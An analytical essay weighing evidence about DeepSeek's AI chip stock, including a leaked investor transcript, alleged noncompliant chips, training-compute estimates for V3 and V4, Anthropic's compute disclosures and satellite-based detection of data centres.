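Beliūnas finds further support in DeepSeek's pricing. In the transcript, Liang says that the company sets its prices so that a server earns back its cost in ten months, which means that a server lasting five years would bring in six times its cost. In early 2025 DeepSeek published a theoretical profit margin of 545% on running its models, or revenue of about 6.5 times cost. This close match is only mild support, because a server that lasted three years would bring in just 3.6 times its cost, and anyone could have looked up the published margin.

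People who attended the meeting can better judge the transcript, and the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported that investors had confirmed it. An investor can reliably confirm that the meeting took place and that Liang talked this way, but after two months few would remember whether he said 20,000 chips or 12,000.

DeepSeek's silence is slightly more informative here than it was after the Blackwell allegations. The company did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the transcript, and neither it nor Liang had confirmed the text when Zhang's article appeared. DeepSeek usually ignores such questions, but it was about to sign agreements with new investors, so it had an unusually good reason to expose a forgery. If there was a 40% chance that it would have disowned a fake and a 5% chance that it would have disowned a genuine text, its silence was about 1.6 times as likely if the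 text was genuine (0.95 / 0.60).

### The paused fundraising

DeepSeek's actions are stronger evidence than its silence. It closed its first funding round in June and within weeks began talks on a second, seeking at least 10 billion yuan. Fan and Li reported on 25 July that the company had told some would-be backers who expected to sign in the coming days that they would not be doing so. Their unnamed sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration over online reports of what he had said to investors.

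He would also have been annoyed if the transcript was invented, but he could have told the backers it was false and carried on. Stopping makes more sense if he thought someone in the first round had betrayed his confidence. The pause may therefore have been three times as likely if the transcript was genuine as if it was invented.

Someone who started at even odds could multiply that ratio of 3 by the 1.6 for DeepSeek's silence and perhaps 2 for the match with earlier reports. The odds would rise to 9.6 to 1, a probability of 91%. These ratios are guesses, and the result applies only to the claim that Liang broadly said what the transcript attributes to him.

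The pause was short. DeepSeek had resumed the talks by early August and hoped to keep them quiet, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek resumes second funding round at pre-money valuation of 500b yuan*. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reported that it had raised $15 billion by October, nearly double its initial target. Chips were no easier to buy in August than in July, so a shortage would not explain why DeepSeek resumed so soon, and some readers were wrong to take the pause as a response to one.

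### One sum of money in two versions

A report based on a genuine recording can still contain a wrong number. A user of the forum Hacker News quoted an English translation of the PDF in which Liang says that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent "all five hundred billion yuan". In Zhang's article, Liang makes the same point about the money from the first round, which was just over 50 billion yuan.

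The error probably comes from the translation. Chinese speakers count large sums in *yi*, a unit of 100 million, so 500 *yi* is 50 billion. A translator who takes *yi* to mean "billion" makes the sum ten times too large.

Liang's other figures also show which version is right. He says such a model would need around 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Fifty billion yuan is about $7.4 billion, or $148,000 per chip, which is high but conceivable if the price includes a data centre and a middleman's premium. With 500 billion yuan, DeepSeek could have paid almost $1.5 million per chip, and Liang would have had no reason to say it could not afford them.

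Most numbers in the transcript cannot be checked this way. The blog's author warns that the figures for chips, revenue and model size all rest on this one source. Wu points to a passage where one word reverses the meaning. Liang seems to describe "not open-sourcing" as a concession by DeepSeek, although he insists elsewhere that the company will keep publishing its models.

Later articles added errors. Zhang wrote that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" chips, but Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* changed these to H100s. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang's figure for DeepSeek may likewise have changed from Hopper chips to H100s.

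### What Liang says about DeepSeek's chips

According to Zhang, most of the hardware counted in the 20,000 figure had arrived in the previous two months. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would like to spend the whole funding round on chips within half a year but could not find enough at a reasonable price.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. That is about 2% of the 750,000 950PR chips Huawei planned to ship in 2026, and 8% of the 200,000 that Liang said a model on the scale of the largest American ones would need. The small allocation is plausible, since in April Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) described ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushing to order the same chips.

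Liang equated the 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested this four-to-one ratio. He calculates that matching one Blackwell takes 4.5 to 5.1 950-series chips in raw speed and about three to five Ascends in inference. For training he puts the ratio at eight to ten, because the whole cluster has to exchange data constantly. The 16,000 chips would then do the training work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. He concludes that they could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but that this does not show Huawei chips did V4's pre-training.

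It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes the Huawei chips. Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so by Liang's ratio the Huawei chips allocated to DeepSeek would be worth about 9,200 H100-equivalents. If the 20,000 includes them, Nvidia chips made up little more than half of DeepSeek's computing power, and many of the chips that arrived recently may have been Huawei's.

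### The "noncompliant" chips

Liang's most damaging remark was that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said this while explaining why the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did. In ChinaTalk's account, he added that his company bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

This may be an admission of smuggling, as many readers will assume, but it does not establish which chips he meant, how many there were, or whether DeepSeek had already bought any. "Can acquire" might describe an option the company had not used. It is also unclear whose rules the chips would break. He probably meant American export controls, but Beijing also objects to some Nvidia purchases. Even if he meant banned American chips, they could have been H100s from a local dealer, which would not confirm that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells.

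The remark is still useful evidence because it does not depend on American officials or The Information's sources. It also fits smuggling better than renting, since a company that rents computing power in Malaysia does not acquire the chips. The earlier calculation assumed that DeepSeek had used Blackwells and that renting was initially three times as likely as smuggling. It gave a 60% probability of smuggling, which rises to 75% if the remark has a likelihood ratio of 2. A higher ratio would be hard to justify for a few translated words from an unconfirmed recording.

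### What Liang stood to gain

Liang had reasons to make DeepSeek look short of chips. A shortage excuses its lag behind American developers and gives investors' money an obvious use. It also makes the company's models more impressive, since he claims to have built them with a twentieth of the Americans' computing power. He even blames the shortage for every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent. Wu calls that claim overreaching.

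DeepSeek's founder was under less pressure to impress than most founders at such a meeting, because the company had already chosen most of the investors. But the law would have done little to stop him from understating how many chips it had. Investors are more likely to sue a founder who claims assets he doesn't have than one who has more than he said. The figure of 20,000 could therefore be too low even if the transcript reports it correctly.

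The remark about noncompliant chips weakened his story of scarcity, and it could have given American investigators a reason to look at DeepSeek's suppliers. At most, it reassured investors that the company could still buy chips with their money. People seldom invent admissions that could hurt them, so the remark is more credible than the figure of 20,000, though much vaguer.

### Comparing 20,000 with 50,000

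Liang's figure appears to contradict SemiAnalysis's estimate because the two use different units. Liang gave an equivalent, while SemiAnalysis estimated the number of Hopper chips DeepSeek had access to in January 2025, about 50,000, of which 30,000 were slow H20s. An H100 or H800 runs at 989 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) and an H20 at 148, so by computing speed the 50,000 chips equal only about 24,500 H100s.

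The change of units accounts for 25,500 of the 30,000 difference between 50,000 and 20,000. At 312 teraflops each, the 10,000 older A100s would add about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

This assumes that Liang's unit was something like an H100, measured by computing speed. If he had compared the chips by how fast they read their memory, each H20 would count as about 1.2 H100s, and the 50,000 chips would come to almost 56,000 H100 equivalents. If he had meant 20,000 H20s, DeepSeek would have had the computing speed of only 3,000 H100s. An H100 measured by computing speed is the most natural reading, but none of the published versions defines the unit.

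### Why the dates still conflict

The totals of 24,500 and 20,000 H100-equivalents do not confirm each other, even though they are close. They describe the company sixteen months apart, and Liang said that most of his chips were new. If more than half of the 20,000 arrived between late March and late May 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then, although SemiAnalysis had credited it with 24,500 over a year earlier. If both accounts were right and DeepSeek had kept its old chips, the total in May would have been above 34,500.

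Even if DeepSeek ordered the H20s but never received them, they cannot explain the discrepancy, because together they amount to only 4,500 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s alone are more than twice what Liang's account allows. DeepSeek is also unlikely to have got rid of those chips, given how hard Liang said it was to find chips.

The figures may differ because Liang and SemiAnalysis counted different things. SemiAnalysis included chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. Liang was talking to people buying shares in DeepSeek, so he may have counted only DeepSeek's own chips. Both figures could then be roughly right, but his would understate the computing power available to DeepSeek.

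SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated. DeepSeek has acknowledged the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which together come to about 5,200 H100-equivalents, well within Liang's limit. Press stories that repeated SemiAnalysis's larger figure do not make it more likely. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* shows that a committee of the US House of Representatives took its breakdown from SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia H20 restrictions* stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained R1 on all 50,000 chips, but DeepSeek later put the number at 512.

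Or the transcript may be wrong about the dates. One misheard word could turn "some" of the hardware into "most" of it, and we can't check this against the transcript's other figures, as we could with the 50 billion yuan. The transcript is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek itself owned 10,000 H100s in early 2025, but it isn't strong enough to rule that out.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, so new chips that arrived in late March or afterwards almost certainly came too late for the model's pre-training. If Liang's account is accurate, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on the smaller stock it had before then, on chips that belonged to High-Flyer, or on rented ones.

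## What published papers and released models reveal about hidden hardware

DeepSeek has not named the chips it used to pre-train V4, but it has published the model's size and how much text it was trained on. Outsiders can use those two numbers to estimate how much computation the training took and how long a given set of chips would have needed. DeepSeek's papers also contain smaller clues, such as the number formats and programming tools its engineers used.

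### Estimating the calculation behind a model

The usual estimate is a single multiplication:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

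V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The formula therefore uses only the 37 billion parameters that are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek reported using 2,664,000 hours of H800 time for pre-training, which is 9.6 billion seconds. To finish pre-training in that time, each chip must have done about 343 trillion useful operations a second. That is about 35% of the 989 trillion an H800 can in theory do in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It never reaches 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large training runs commonly fall between 30% and 50%, so DeepSeek's claim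 is feasible.

The percentage of the chip's maximum speed that DeepSeek reached depends on which maximum one uses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes training largely in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip is twice as fast as in 16-bit formats. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's FP8 maximum as 1,979 trillion operations a second, and DeepSeek's H800s calculate at the same speed. DeepSeek reached only 17% of that maximum.

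The check could have exposed a false claim of, say, 300,000 chip-hours, because V3's pre-training would have taken 461,000 even at the full FP8 speed. But the check relies on numbers DeepSeek supplied. Outsiders can count V3's parameters in the published files, but not the tokens used in training. If DeepSeek had reported half the true number of tokens and half the true hours, the utilization would still come out at 35%.

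*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with more detailed formulas. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for all of V3's training. The prediction also starts from DeepSeek's description of the model, so it supports the arithmetic but doesn't confirm that the description is accurate.

The formula also cannot show how many chips DeepSeek had. The reported hours fit 2,048 chips running for 54 days or 50,000 chips running for a little over two days. V3's efficiency is therefore not evidence against SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's total stock.

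### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* give a cost of $2.9 million for training V3, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because the paper assumes a lower price for computing than DeepSeek's $2 an hour per chip.

The $5.6 million excludes earlier research, inference and salaries. It also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

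Because the figure is a notional rent, it also doesn't measure what DeepSeek spent on hardware. DeepSeek could own $1.6 billion worth of servers, as SemiAnalysis estimated, and still truthfully report that one run used $5.6 million worth of server time.

### V4 could have come from old chips or new ones

V4 has a large version, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the active parameters and training tokens for both, so the same formula applies. The table assumes that each H800 runs as fast as it did when training V3.

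| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| H800-hours | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |
| Days on 2,048 H800s | 54 | 41 | 160 |
| Days on 10,000 H800s | 11 | 8 | 33 |

V4-Flash took less compute than V3, although it came out 16 months later. DeepSeek could have pre-trained both versions of V4, one after the other, in less than seven months on the 2,048 H800s it disclosed in 2024. It probably did not, but the size of the models does not prove that it had other chips.

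These times are somewhat too short. The formula ignores attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes much more computation when the text is long. DeepSeek also had trouble keeping V4's training stable and sometimes had to return to an earlier saved state, whereas it reported no such setbacks for V3. Finally, the estimate leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged their abilities into one. Even if all this doubled the work, 10,000 H800s could have finished V4-Pro in a little over two months.

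Newer chips would have done the job in smaller numbers. An Nvidia B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H800, so at the same utilization about 4,300 B200s would do the work of 10,000 H800s. Unemployment Labs' estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro corresponds to about two months of training. High-Flyer's 10,000 old A100s would have needed three and a half months.

The size of V4 is about equally likely whether DeepSeek used Blackwells or Hoppers, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The patterns DePue found in the weights are more useful because, unlike the number of operations, they depend on how a chip does its arithmetic.

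### The chips that V4's paper does not name

DeepSeek's V3 paper has a section on the company's computing cluster and a table of chip-hours. The V4 paper covers software and training settings in great detail but has no such section or table.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists what many other developers have disclosed about their hardware. It gives 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for MiniMax-M1, both Chinese models. The list has gaps, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which it gives 2.1 million H100-hours but no number of chips.

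DeepSeek's failure to name the chips it used to train V4 is more informative than its failure to answer journalists, because the company had named the H800 for both V3 and R1. If it had trained V4 on the same lawful chips, it could have named them again with little downside.

On the other hand, V3's paper brought DeepSeek much unwelcome attention from Washington, and a cautious company might have stopped naming chips for that reason alone. Suppose DeepSeek had a 90% chance of leaving out the chips if they were Blackwells and a 60% chance if they were H800s. The omission would then be 1.5 times as likely with Blackwells, which would raise a reader's belief in them from 50% to 60%. The omission would hardly help to separate smuggled Blackwells from rented ones, since DeepSeek could have lost access to a foreign data centre by naming it.

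The omission is much stronger evidence against the idea that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Chinese chips. Developers who manage this tend to advertise it. The full title of the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the image generator as trained entirely on accelerators developed in China, and the paper lists the hardware as 224 Hygon K100 AI chips. DeepSeek had more reason to advertise such a result, because Beijing wanted proof that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's.

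If there was only a 15% chance that DeepSeek would have kept quiet about the achievement of training on Huawei chips, and a 90% chance that it would have kept quiet about using Nvidia chips, its silence was one sixth as likely with Huawei chips as with Nvidia chips. A reader who had given Huawei a 30% chance of having supplied the training chips should then lower that to about 7%. The estimate should stay a little above zero because DeepSeek might have wanted to hide how few Huawei chips it had or how badly they worked.

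### What the 4-bit numbers show

V4 stores most of its weights in FP4, a compact format with only 16 possible values per number. Blackwell chips can multiply FP4 numbers directly, unlike Hopper chips, so the format looks like a sign that the developer used Blackwell.

DeepSeek's description of the training weakens this argument. The company introduced FP4 during post-training, to adapt the model to the coarser numbers before release, so the format is not evidence about the pre-training chips. At each step, the software kept a precise 32-bit copy of every weight, rounded it to FP4, converted the result to FP8 and did the calculation in FP8. Converting from FP4 to FP8 loses nothing, because FP8 can represent every value that the FP4 weights took. DeepSeek writes that it could therefore reuse its FP8 training system without modification. It had built the original version of that system for V3,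 on H800s.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same variety of FP4, called MXFP4, and trained it on H100s, which cannot multiply in FP4 either.

Older chips can also run the finished V4. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash with its FP4 weights on four AMD MI250s, accelerators from 2021. They produced up to 1,327 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests. The MI250 has no hardware for FP4, so the software has to unpack the numbers first. This takes extra time, but the smaller files still save memory.

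One detail does point towards newer hardware. V4 has an indexer, which chooses the parts of a long text that the model should consult. DeepSeek writes that the indexer does all its multiplication in FP4 and that this makes it faster. A Hopper chip would gain much less from this, because it would have to convert the numbers before multiplying them. DeepSeek's engineers must therefore have had in mind a chip that can multiply FP4 numbers directly.

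That chip could have been a Blackwell, but Huawei's Ascend 950 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek may also not have owned such a chip yet and may have been planning for ones its users would have later. It says that multiplying FP4 by FP8 is no faster than FP8 alone on existing hardware, but that future hardware could make it a third more efficient.

DeepSeek's use of FP4 is weak evidence that it pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2. The evidence would have been stronger if DeepSeek had used FP4 throughout pre-training, because the main benefit there is speed on chips that support it.

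### How "tested on Huawei" became "trained on Huawei"

In the V4 paper, DeepSeek's engineers write that they validated one technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. The technique is for mixture-of-experts models, whose sub-networks, or experts, sit on different chips that must constantly send each other data. The engineers divided the experts into small groups so that the chips could calculate with one group while data for the next was still arriving.

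The reported gains were speed-ups in running the model, of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times in cases where a quick response matters. One of those cases is part of post-training, when a model has to generate many answers to learn by trial and error. DeepSeek did not claim to have pre-trained anything on Huawei's chips.

After Huawei confirmed that its chips could run V4, some news outlets mistakenly reported that DeepSeek had *trained* the model on them. A reader who sees "validated on Huawei" in a paper about training a model could easily assume that the training happened there. The mistake also suited supporters of Chinese chips, who could call V4 a triumph, and opponents of export controls, who could call it proof that the controls had failed.

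Other details in the paper suggest that DeepSeek did the training on Nvidia chips. Its engineers compared their code with hand-written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and published only the CUDA version of the new communication scheme. One of their attention programs uses "thread-block clusters", a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so it would not run on an A100. They mention "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, but call Huawei's chips NPUs.

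DeepSeek also wanted pre-training, post-training and inference to produce results identical to the last bit. This is hard with chips from different makers, which may add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If DeepSeek did its post-training on Nvidia chips, that goal gave it a reason to do the pre-training on them too.

The published details are perhaps five times as likely if V4's pre-training ran on Nvidia chips as if it ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek could have written a second set of programs for Ascend and kept it private. The details don't help distinguish between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, because both can run the code described.

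### Training V4 on Huawei chips after its release

Three months after V4 came out, other researchers trained it on Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training both versions on Ascend 910C chips to make them better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The paper comes from a training-platform team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and appears under the institute's name, not Huawei's or DeepSeek's.

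With publicly available software, V4-Pro ran at only 11.67% MFU. The researchers found that this was partly because the chips spent 52% of their working time exchanging data. V4's sparse attention also slowed the model down. Its backward step, which works out how the parameters should change, took more calculation time than any other operation. During that step, the chip's arithmetic units were busy less than 10% of the time, and most of the remaining time was spent moving small pieces of data.

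The researchers divided the model differently among the chips, moved some data to ordinary computer memory and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest programs. Utilization rose to 34.22%, almost what DeepSeek got from its H800s with V3.

Huawei rates the 910C at about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second. 34.22% of that is about 257 trillion, three quarters of what each H800 achieved for V3. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips could do the computation for V4-Pro's pre-training in 44 days, compared with about 128 days using the original software. Speed alone therefore does not rule out pre-training on Huawei chips.

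But the experiment was far smaller than a pre-training run. For the final fine-tuning of V4-Flash, the researchers made 220 updates, each based on 128 texts of at most 8,192 tokens. That is at most 231 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained the same model on 32 trillion, about 140,000 times as many. The researchers used 128 processors, and a developer that runs thousands for weeks has to deal with many more breakdowns. DeepSeek had reportedly failed in an earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips.

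The low starting point is also weak evidence that DeepSeek did not pre-train V4 on Ascends. If it had, it would have needed a fast program for the backward step of sparse attention, and Huawei would have liked other customers to have it. Yet in July 2026 Li and colleagues still had to write much of this software themselves. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek may have kept its version secret.

### What a memory limit can rule out

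A chip's memory can be a better clue than its speed, because software can make up for a slow chip by running longer but has to work around limited memory in visible ways. Each processor in the 910C has 64 GB. Li and colleagues found that this was too little for DualPipeV, a variant of the schedule that DeepSeek developed to keep chips busy when a model's layers are spread across them. DualPipeV would have required each processor to hold two portions of the model, and even the schedule they chose, which needed less memory, used up to 54.6 GB.

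DeepSeek writes that it adapted the original schedule, DualPipe, for V4. This is some evidence that V4 was pre-trained on a chip with more memory than the 910C, such as an H800 (80 GB) or a Blackwell (at least 160 GB). The evidence is not decisive, because DeepSeek could have split the model across more chips so that each held less of it.

A disclosed memory limit of 64 GB per accelerator was a more direct clue to the hardware behind LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The limit makes most of the Nvidia chips Chinese developers use very unlikely, because the H100 and H800 have 80 GB, the H20 has 96 GB and the B200 has more than 180 GB. A developer could set aside part of a larger chip's memory, but on an H800 that would waste a fifth of it.

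The 64 GB limit fits Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it also fits the Hygon K100 AI behind JuZhou and each half of AMD's MI250. It narrows the possibilities to a few chips but doesn't show that Meituan used Ascends.

Chip speed can narrow the possibilities further. The K100 AI performs 196 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a fifth of an H800's speed. For a model that took as much calculation as V4-Pro, a developer would need about 50,000 K100 AIs to match 10,000 H800s. The larger the model, the more likely a developer limited to 64 GB used something faster, such as the 910C.

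V4's paper contains no such limit. It does give a minimum speed for the links between chips, which is one gigabyte a second for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. But the user of almost any modern chip could try to meet that minimum, so it excludes very little.

### When outsiders have to guess a model's size

The formula works for DeepSeek because the company publishes its models. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, doesn't disclose how many parameters its models have or how many tokens they were trained on, so outsiders have to infer the amount of computation from prices, response speeds, known data centres and the quality of the models' answers.

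On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. It also reported, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and added that some of the models below this level had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

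Anthropic had already corrected such an estimate in early 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). The two statements are consistent, since $30 million would pay for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of 10²⁶, at DeepSeek's assumed rent and V3's speed.

People probably guessed too high because they assumed a better model meant a bigger training run. Kaplan's figures show that this assumption can be wrong. He compared each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before any post-training, with a score for its general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 model scored 149, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, which normally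 takes more pre-training. The differences in score came largely from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Estimating a model's training compute from its performance could also produce errors for DeepSeek's models. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's base version has about as much knowledge as V4-Pro and matches or beats it on several reasoning and coding tests, though it scores lower on a long-text test (45.2 compared with 51.5). Yet it activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, about a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, someone who assumed that similar performance meant equal training compute would overestimate V4.1-Flash's compute about threefold.

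Kaplan's statement only partly corrects the public estimates, because it covers "most" models and gives an upper limit without individual figures. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who has long made such estimates, points out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶. His higher estimates for those models might therefore be right.

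Estimates based on released models leave out internal ones. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer's chips may spend months on models that outsiders never see, so even a perfect estimate for every published model would understate the developer's total training.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the numbers, and the company has an interest in reporting a low figure. It makes Anthropic's researchers look efficient and supports the company's argument that regulators should not rely on the size of a training run alone. But the statement is more believable than a purely flattering one, because McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and Anthropic is asking for a stricter threshold that would cover more of its own models.

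If it is accurate, it also casts some doubt on Liang's reported claim that DeepSeek built its models with a twentieth of the Americans' computing power. Twenty times V4-Pro's pre-training would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed. Liang may have meant the companies' total stocks of chips, or only the largest American models, for which the comparison could still hold.

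Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for covering a large developer's models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the lower threshold. Including post-training and attention would probably bring the total above 10²⁵, but DeepSeek has not published enough to calculate the operations used for either.

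## What buildings, power supply and satellite images can show

A large stock of accelerators needs a building, a heavy electricity supply and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can therefore estimate the size of a data centre even if its owner never mentions it. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such estimates in *Data Centers*, which covers 99 sites that can together power 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment.

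### From fans on a roof to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts learn of most sites from news stories, company announcements and other databases. If they know only the town, they search satellite images of the area for newly cleared land and for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, so sometimes only the cables are visible.

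Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. In sharp images, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and the analysts calculate:

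IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computers can draw at once. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, for example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit. American permits often also list each backup generator and its capacity. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, so analysts rely more on images there.

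Repeated satellite images can show when a building starts operating. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, one building had its cooling towers by March 2026, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore did not count the building as fully operational. By 12 May, the image showed coloured smears from the fans, a sign that they were turning, and cars parked in front of the building.

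The last step, from power to chips, is the least certain. Analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, so they have to know the type of chip. Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner probably had at the time.

The VNET Bayin campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an estimate of computing capacity depends on the assumed chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the IT power at 221 MW and converts it into 123,000 H100-equivalents on the assumption that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, gets about twice as much computing speed from each megawatt. With chips that efficient, the same cooling equipment in Ulanqab would imply about 260,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also marks the campus's supposed user, ByteDance, as "speculative". The entry is therefore weak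 evidence that ByteDance runs Huawei chips there, because both the user and the chip type are guesses.

Epoch's estimates of power are better than its estimates of chips. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half what Epoch's model predicts, but Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch could check the model against other evidence, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It adjusted the model to fit some of the reference data, so the model may be less accurate on new sites.

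Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it realised was impossible for a building of that size.

### Sites too small to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before each detection method fails. It concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

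A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are little help in finding a site as small as the container, because millions of businesses use as much power. Investigators would also need the power company's cooperation.

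The 10 MW limit is based on one small test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. But the largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That percentage appears to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. It was a share of computing power, so applying it to a count of chips is imprecise. Epoch put its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

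Epoch's analysts look for the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and add a planned site only after construction starts. A gigawatt campus in Ohio is much more likely to appear in the catalogue than a rented hall in Hangzhou, so neither percentage is the chance that Epoch would find a particular site.

The Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly used for V4 would have been easy to miss in satellite images. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which equals roughly 4,600 to 5,750 H100-equivalents. That is about half the size of the smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. If nobody has spotted the cluster, that is very weak evidence against a US official's claim that it is in Inner Mongolia.

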